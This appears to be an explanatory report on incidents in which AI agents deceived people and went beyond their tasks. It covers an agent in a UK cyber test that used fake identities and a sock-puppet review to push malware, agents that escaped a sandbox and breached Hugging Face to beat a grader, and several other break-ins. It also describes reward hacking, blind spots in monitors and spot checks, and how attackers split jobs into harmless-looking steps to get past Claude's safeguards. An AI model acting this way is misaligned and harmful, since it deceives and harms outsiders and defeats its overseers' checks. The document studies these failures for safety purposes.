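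The criticism applies well to a single alarming transcript. It applies less to MASK, which compares each statement with neutral answers from the same model, or to the OpenAI and Apollo study, which changed the model's reasoning and measured the effect. Researchers can partly avoid the problem with vocabulary by counting how often a model's false statements help with its task, without deciding whether the model intends anything. Staging is harder to avoid, because a scenario that gives a model a strong incentive to deceive rarely looks like ordinary work.

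### False identities and a real maintainer

The clearest case so far came from a cybersecurity test. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, on the live internet and in some cases against real people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, in which it set up attack tools on public internet services.

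One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a single effort. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. When its attempts failed, it searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it wrongly believed was connected to the test. It decided to get malicious code into the project, expecting a machine in the test to download it. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but one of the people who run it has to accept the change, so the agent turned to them.

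The agent presented the malicious code as a fix for a crash. It also researched the two maintainers and emailed them under invented names, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Some messages contained harmful code, and in others the agent tried to persuade people to run or approve it. The agent also posted a fake automated notice, intended for other AI agents, saying that the change had been approved.

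A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned others that it was malware. The agent denied this. It then posted from a second account it controlled, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it delayed this second message so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to publicly thank the second for its independent check.

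The agent later replaced the harmful code with another version and claimed to have corrected a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. Elsewhere in the incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

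AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It said the incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The agent's denial is hard to read as a mistake. The agent had written the harmful code itself, so it was not repeating a false source. Its false statements all helped get the code accepted, and it took several steps to hide what it was doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed other break-ins by their agents, but Semafor notes that those involved no obvious attempt to con humans.

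It is less clear how much the case shows about agents in general. Willison found it unsurprising, because AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents open access to the internet. Semafor points out that the agents were supposed to attack, because the test was of cyberattack skills, although Anthropic tells Claude in its own guidelines to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Human security testers also lie to people, but with the consent of the organisation they are testing.

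UK AISI accepts part of this criticism. In some runs, a faulty instruction ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. AISI also had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. But some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. AISI stresses that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

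A publicity stunt seems unlikely here, although some commentators wondered whether the incidents were meant to show how powerful the new models were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has no model to sell, and its report includes an embarrassing admission that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

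In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent wrote at one stage that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but later treated the developers as part of the exercise.

The fake review was deceptive even if the agent took the maintainer for a scripted character, because the agent wrote its messages to mislead whoever read them. It remains unclear whether the agent knew that it was attacking somebody outside the exercise. The statement that the maintainer was simulated was false, but like "the tests passed", it could have come from a guess, from a bad source, or from ignoring the record because that was convenient.

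In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which it was. They took the summary that the agent was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it direct questions. A second program simulated the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

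After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. The size of the gap between models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

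The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also one-sided. In one common example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks causes it, though their evidence for this is indirect.

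Anthropic found the same pattern when it investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%. Copies of the model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the answer (27%, compared with 13%). Anthropic had said in July that the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements.

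But other results from the same investigation make it harder to say that the model knew the truth and hid it. In replays where the latest output stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never went through with the original upload, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. AISI's 16 additions may therefore have had so little effect partly because they were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and considers its attempts to read the model's internal state inconclusive.

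The AISI incident involved two kinds of falsehood. The agent deceived the people it wrote to about who it was and what its code did. Its claim that these people were simulated looks more like an error that its goal consistently biased. Such an error is worse for an operator than a random one, because it nearly always favours the agent continuing.

### Other models in the same situation

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model gets a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and learns that earlier attempts have failed. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

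| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low rate doesn't always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly gave a better reason: the attack was harmful or outside the task.

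The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from spotting such tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, since in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Those attacks were still outside its instructions.

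The rates also depend on the scenario. When Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In another simulation built by Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, far above their rates in AISI's scenarios, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 did worst in all three experiments, but none of them gives a reliable figure for how often any of these models would behave this way in ordinary work.

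### Why checks for honest error fail

Many safety checks work because honest mistakes don't adapt to them. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful changes, and they err independently, only 1% get past both. The agent in the AISI incident controlled the second reviewer. With these error rates, a maintainer who trusted that review would have thought the chance of missing a harmful change was 1% when it was still 10%.

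Spot checks have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent files 1,000 reports, and 5% are wrong by accident. A supervisor who checks a random 100 will find about five errors and can estimate the rest. If the agent can tell which reports the supervisor will check, it can make those accurate, and the supervisor then learns nothing about the other 900. Testing a model before release is also a spot check, which is why researchers worry about models that recognise tests.

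Whether reading an agent's reasoning helps also depends on whether the reasoning is sound. Anthropic found that automated monitors which review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the package upload by Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Such a monitor can therefore miss a mistaken agent with convincing arguments as easily as a lying one. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

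The checks that worked in July were independent of the agent's account of itself. Somebody ran the suspicious code in isolation and saw what it did, and a maintainer refused to accept it despite the apparent endorsement. A user who reads that "the tests passed" can likewise easily rerun them. It is much harder to check a report that an agent has examined a million lines of code and found no vulnerabilities, because the only way to be sure is to repeat the search.

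## What happens when an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do?

An agent can go beyond its task without lying to anyone. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outsiders' computers, mostly during testing by their developers. In the cases with detailed public accounts, the agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they broke in.

### A blocked task and a forbidden shortcut

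Agents usually overreach when the permitted route to a goal fails or is slow and a forbidden route would score just as well. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on an attack by its agents in July 2026. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a certain update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrative rights, and used those rights to change the time. It earned a reward for the result, and such rewards make a model more likely to behave the same way again.

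Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a trained system satisfies the measure its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. OpenAI cites its own work on the problem from a decade ago. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, also traces the recent incidents to this older problem.

Current models have many more shortcuts to choose from. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, says in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* that because the models can hack, they will turn to hacking as one possible way to reach an objective.

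Punishing the shortcuts in training helps only if the grader notices them. Suppose the permitted route is impossible, the forbidden one always works, and a correct result earns 1 point. If the grader catches a cheat with probability *d* and deducts *L* points for it, cheating earns an average of

(1 − d) − dL

points, while giving up earns 0. With a penalty of 1 point, cheating pays unless the grader catches at least half of the cheats. With a penalty of 3 points, it has to catch at least a quarter. A grader that looks only at the result catches none. The model doesn't have to do this calculation, because training strengthens whatever has earned points.

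OpenAI reports that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But it has trouble distinguishing reward hacks from legitimate shortcuts, since people often want an agent to find them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The agents ran without the usual safeguards, in sandboxes meant to have no internet connection.

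Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because not every flaw allows an exploit. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate. They could install software from an internal package store, and they found they could also leave messages there. Some of them reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the store. They found passwords and access keys that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into the company. According to OpenAI, they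 ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code.

The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity benchmarks. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and report the break-in to the police.

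Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events, commercial AI models blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

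### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiment. But among 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

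Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret values that count as a solution. They could have submitted these values and passed, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. Much of their later effort, including the attack, went into defeating this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

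Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the possibility that they were looking for ready-made solutions. Both explanations fit with agents taking a shortcut when their task was blocked, since either kind of information could have helped them get a passing score.

The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined it anyway, so a misunderstanding of the rules doesn't explain what they did. They seldom tried to mislead people, though. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents' attempts to falsify records were nearly always aimed at the automatic grader. He also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the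 activity and the research model for most of the rest.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only its own score. This is partly because the agents who recruited them looked for volunteers with little to lose. One recruiter told an agent that it had already spoiled its chances of passing. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, and OpenAI suspects that this came from training models to work in teams. So the agents seem to have been following habits learned in training as well as pursuing their scores.

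The investigation had considerable limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, could not question the research model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they write that, except where noted, the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack from the investigation.

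OpenAI's own report gives an unflattering account of that response. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and staff decided that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the store, so they shut it down and repaired it. They restarted cybersecurity tests two days later, and the agents had a new message board the day after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

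### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model had broken into real systems.

All six were exercises from the testing company Irregular, in which the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did.

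In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package that Anthropic later investigated in detail. It had found a document telling a fictional company's programmers to install a package that didn't exist, so it published one under that name. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to raise money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security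 company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used passwords stolen from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the company as unconnected to the exercise and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all the incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

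Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Given the false instruction, that view is reasonable for the early part of each run. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, or why Mythos 5 dismissed its correct suspicion that it was on the open internet. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 fell short regardless of what it believed. The research model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the model had already broken in by then.

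Less is public about two similar cases. According to Scientific American, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, mentions in passing that a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. These accounts support the claim that overreach occurs with models from several developers, but they give too little detail about the models' instructions to show why it happened.

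### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using for internet research on medical spending broke into an Australian government website. It had no instruction to hack anything, and it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

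When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records or passwords. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the site's refusals as clear signals that the agent worked around. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

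The break-in took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later.

A government investigation confirmed that no confidential patient data had been compromised, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, stronger security for government agencies and changes to criminal law. Compulsory reporting would address the twelve-week delay, but developers can only report incidents they have found, and OpenAI took almost eight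 weeks to document the break-in.

### How the agents got out

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment before they attacked Hugging Face. The Anthropic and Meta tests had internet access by mistake. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for the July test in which Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer. The Medicare agent also had internet access on purpose, because its research required it.

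These causes need different fixes. OpenAI needed stronger barriers because its agents had broken through the existing ones. Anthropic needed to check that the barrier it had agreed on with Irregular was in place. If an agent is supposed to use the internet, its operator has to limit what it may do there and monitor whether it complies.

Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the failure common to all these tests. That is true of the Anthropic runs, which nobody was watching closely at the time, and of AISI's, which had only general network monitoring. It is less true of OpenAI, whose alarms went off at least twice before the attack. OpenAI's staff investigated both times, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. More alarms would not have helped much unless someone had the knowledge and authority to stop the tests.

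### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Mitchell argues that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. People built the agents to find exploits, put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments and told them to attack. She worries more about people who will deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm.

The Hugging Face case supports much of this. OpenAI switched off safeguards, set tasks that nobody had shown to be possible, rewarded similar shortcuts in training and restarted its tests after agents had taken over an internal system. Its later experiments also suggest that the setup matters a great deal. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial programming agent. These experiments were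 preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are safer in its products than in its tests.

However, permission to attack one target doesn't extend to other people's computers. A professional hired to test one bank's security would not break into another to find out how the client planned to mark the report. After reading AISI's instructions to its agents, Bruce Schneier defends a view close to Mitchell's in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. He thinks the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. That is a fair description of cases where the instructions failed to put the open internet off limits. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because many of those agents had recognised that they were exceeding their task.

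Mitchell's explanation also barely applies to tasks that involve no hacking. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics. During OpenAI's training runs in May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to attack the package store because it couldn't open some linked files. Another used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face access key to look for a protein database it needed.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the booking system let any user cancel another person's reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. This is one press anecdote, but the assistant was doing an everyday task, and nobody had set up a hacking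 test or switched off safeguards for one.

These examples weaken Mitchell's remark about hacking more than her broader point about human choices. OpenAI chose to run the Medicare agent without its usual safeguards, and whoever built the gym's booking system left out a basic check. But the man who wanted a fitness class made no choice that would have warned him what the agent would do.

### Why developers haven't removed it

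Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, doubts that a quirk of one company's training caused these incidents, because agents at several companies repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop this behaviour and still can't, and that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

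There is good evidence that agents have repeatedly gone beyond what they were asked to do. Besides the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's cases and the Medicare break-in came to light because the Hugging Face attack led companies to search old records, so the cluster of reports from July to September doesn't show that overreach suddenly became more common. None of these counts gives a rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come from cybersecurity tests and most of the other reports don't include a total number of runs.

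Hobbhahn's argument about incentives is weaker, because developers have reasons to keep some of the behaviour. They can sell an agent that keeps trying after its first approach fails. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Axios points out that the same trait helped Claude make progress on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. Training agents to give up sooner would remove much of what customers pay for. It is harder to train an agent to keep trying permitted approaches but stop when only forbidden ones remain.

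Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within their task. In a simulation AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate AISI study of 100 simulated scenarios found a similar gap. The increase may reflect greater ability as well as a stronger tendency to overstep, since a more capable model finds more ways to attack.

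The study of 100 scenarios is also evidence against the stronger reading of Hobbhahn's claim, that developers can't reduce the behaviour at all. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did, although part of that drop may be because the newer model recognised that it was being tested.

Better containment would have prevented most of the break-ins during tests. It offers much less protection once people use agents for errands and research, because an agent that books classes or looks up statistics has to use other people's computers. The owners of those computers often don't know that an agent is using them, and the user may see only that the class is booked.

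## What have criminals and states done with agents so far?

Criminals and government hackers have deliberately used agents to attack companies and ministries, whereas nobody asked the test and research agents of 2026 to break into outsiders' computers. AI developers and security firms have described at least a dozen of these deliberate attacks since late 2025. In all of them, people set the goals and the agents mostly used techniques that defenders already knew.

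### Uplift, and why counting attacks doesn't measure it

The uplift a model gives an attacker is the gain over other means, such as ordinary hacking tools, hired help and other models. Applied to harm,

uplift = harm done with the model − harm the same people would have done without it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, uses a similar definition and looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This uplift is hard to measure because nobody observes what the attackers would have done without the model. The laboratory trial with biology beginners had a comparison group for this purpose, but these cases have none.

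Suppose ten gangs each break into ten companies a month with ordinary tools, then all start using agents and each break into eleven. The number of AI-enabled break-ins rises from 0 to 110 a month, but the uplift is only ten, because the gangs were already making 100 without agents. If instead only one gang adopts agents and goes from 10 break-ins a month to 60, there are fewer AI-enabled break-ins, 60, but a larger uplift of 50.

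Published counts of attacks by agents can rise even if agents haven't enabled more attacks. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89% in a year, according to Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026). It also saw roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). These increases may mean that agents enabled more attacks, that existing attackers switched to agents, or that CrowdStrike got better at recognising the tools.

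Output can also be a poor measure of influence. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to produce political articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, far more than the agency could have written by hand. Most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest, and the network appears to have influenced few people.

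The size of the uplift also depends on whether the attacker's alternative is another model or no AI at all. When Anthropic bans an attacker, the attacker may switch to another company's model, so the uplift from Claude is smaller than the uplift from AI in general. The uplift from a single model matters to a developer deciding whether to release it, but a hospital preparing for attacks needs to know what attackers can do with any available model.

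### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using the programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

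To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. They also built a harness that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a machine or checking a password, which looked harmless on their own. The harness connected Claude mainly to open-source tools that security testers use every day.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
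|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several networks in parallel | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it and used it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
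| Taking data | Searched databases, downloaded the contents and sorted them by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Record-keeping | Wrote up the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In the two examples with timings, people accounted for 1–14% of the working time. Their share of the control was much larger, because they chose the victims and approved each escalation.

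The estimate is also hard to check. Anthropic based it on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than any person could type them. But the attackers' harness kept track of each attack and moved it from one stage to the next, so some of the model's apparent autonomy came from ordinary program code. GTG-1002 seems to have used a mixture of what Anthropic calls agents and workflows.

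Critics objected that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders look for the same attacker on their own systems. It also published no evidence for the link to China. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution and the 80–90% figure largely on trust. Other companies have since reported campaigns run in a similar way, which makes the general account more believable but doesn't support the exact percentage.

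Claude's errors slowed the attackers down. It frequently overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. A failed login exposes an invented password, but somebody has to judge whether a document is really secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Later attackers automated some of the checking. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose harness retested each finding to confirm that the access still worked before adding it to a report. A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence for every flaw they claimed to have found. Such checks remove many false claims without using a person's time, just as test runs do when a model writes exploits.

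### From preparation to unattended work

Most attackers have used AI less ambitiously than GTG-1002 did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Lack of access to an agent doesn't explain this, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.

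*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes a February 2026 case that involved similarly basic methods. An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attacker reportedly got into several devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. GAO's summary does not specify which steps the AI services performed. The attack needed no new exploit, and a second login check would probably have stopped it.

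GAO also describes a malware laboratory, reported in June 2026, where agents worked more independently. They searched security research for new attack techniques, tried them against different security products in a test environment and reported which techniques escaped detection. The agents did not attack anyone themselves, so any harm depended on what people did with the results.

A Russian espionage group combined that kind of testing with live attacks. Anthropic, which links the group to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, reports that the espionage group's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. If one had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People made each targeting decision. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and in one intrusion it stole more than 300,000 national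 identity records from a North African government body.

People and agents can also take turns in an attack. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign, investigated by the security company Kaspersky, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program that carried out an agent's commands. The agent spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to spread to other machines, collect passwords and export a database.

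Hackers who stole more than 2,000 documents on national security from the government of Tajikistan used an agent to plan the attacks as well as run them. CloudSEK, a Singapore security company, discovered the operation because the hackers had accidentally left one of their servers open to the internet. The server contained their instructions to Hermes, an open-source framework for agents. According to CloudSEK, quoted by Satter for Reuters in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, the attacker told Hermes what to do, and Hermes planned the attacks, ran them, kept notes and wrote reports. Reconnaissance began around mid-August 2026, and the hackers got into Tajikistan's electronic document system a couple of weeks later. The agent then wrote a program to download and sort the files.

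CloudSEK attributes the theft to Silent Lynx, a group that other researchers have tied to Kazakhstan. The hackers spoke Russian, worked Kazakh business hours and often connected through a home internet line there. These details suggest that they were in Kazakhstan but don't show who employed them. Mediafax's *Hackerii au folosit AI pentru a fura peste 2.000 de documente* (2026) reports no sign so far that the Kazakh authorities coordinated the operation. The attackers' own files are better evidence of what an agent did than a count of requests. However, an agent can exaggerate its success in its notes, as Claude did in its reports to GTG-1002.

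Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, used agents against far more targets. On 17 October 2026 it began using ARTEX, an open-source harness for attacks, mostly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Within 11 days it had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike. A main agent assigned tasks to planning and working agents, which shared their findings and, when one route failed, tried another.

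The operator intervened at decision points and supplied things the agents were unlikely to find on their own. Help Net Security reports that, for an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave them a 2022 file from its mail server containing login keys that still worked.

The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations, but told a news site that attackers had compromised about 140. The larger figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA. Vapor Panda's success rate could therefore be from about 4.5% to 70%.

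Some criminals supervise their agents even less. Anthropic describes an associate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. The Chinese-speaking group that demanded evidence from its agents also had 13 of them collecting publicly accessible material on a schedule with nobody present.

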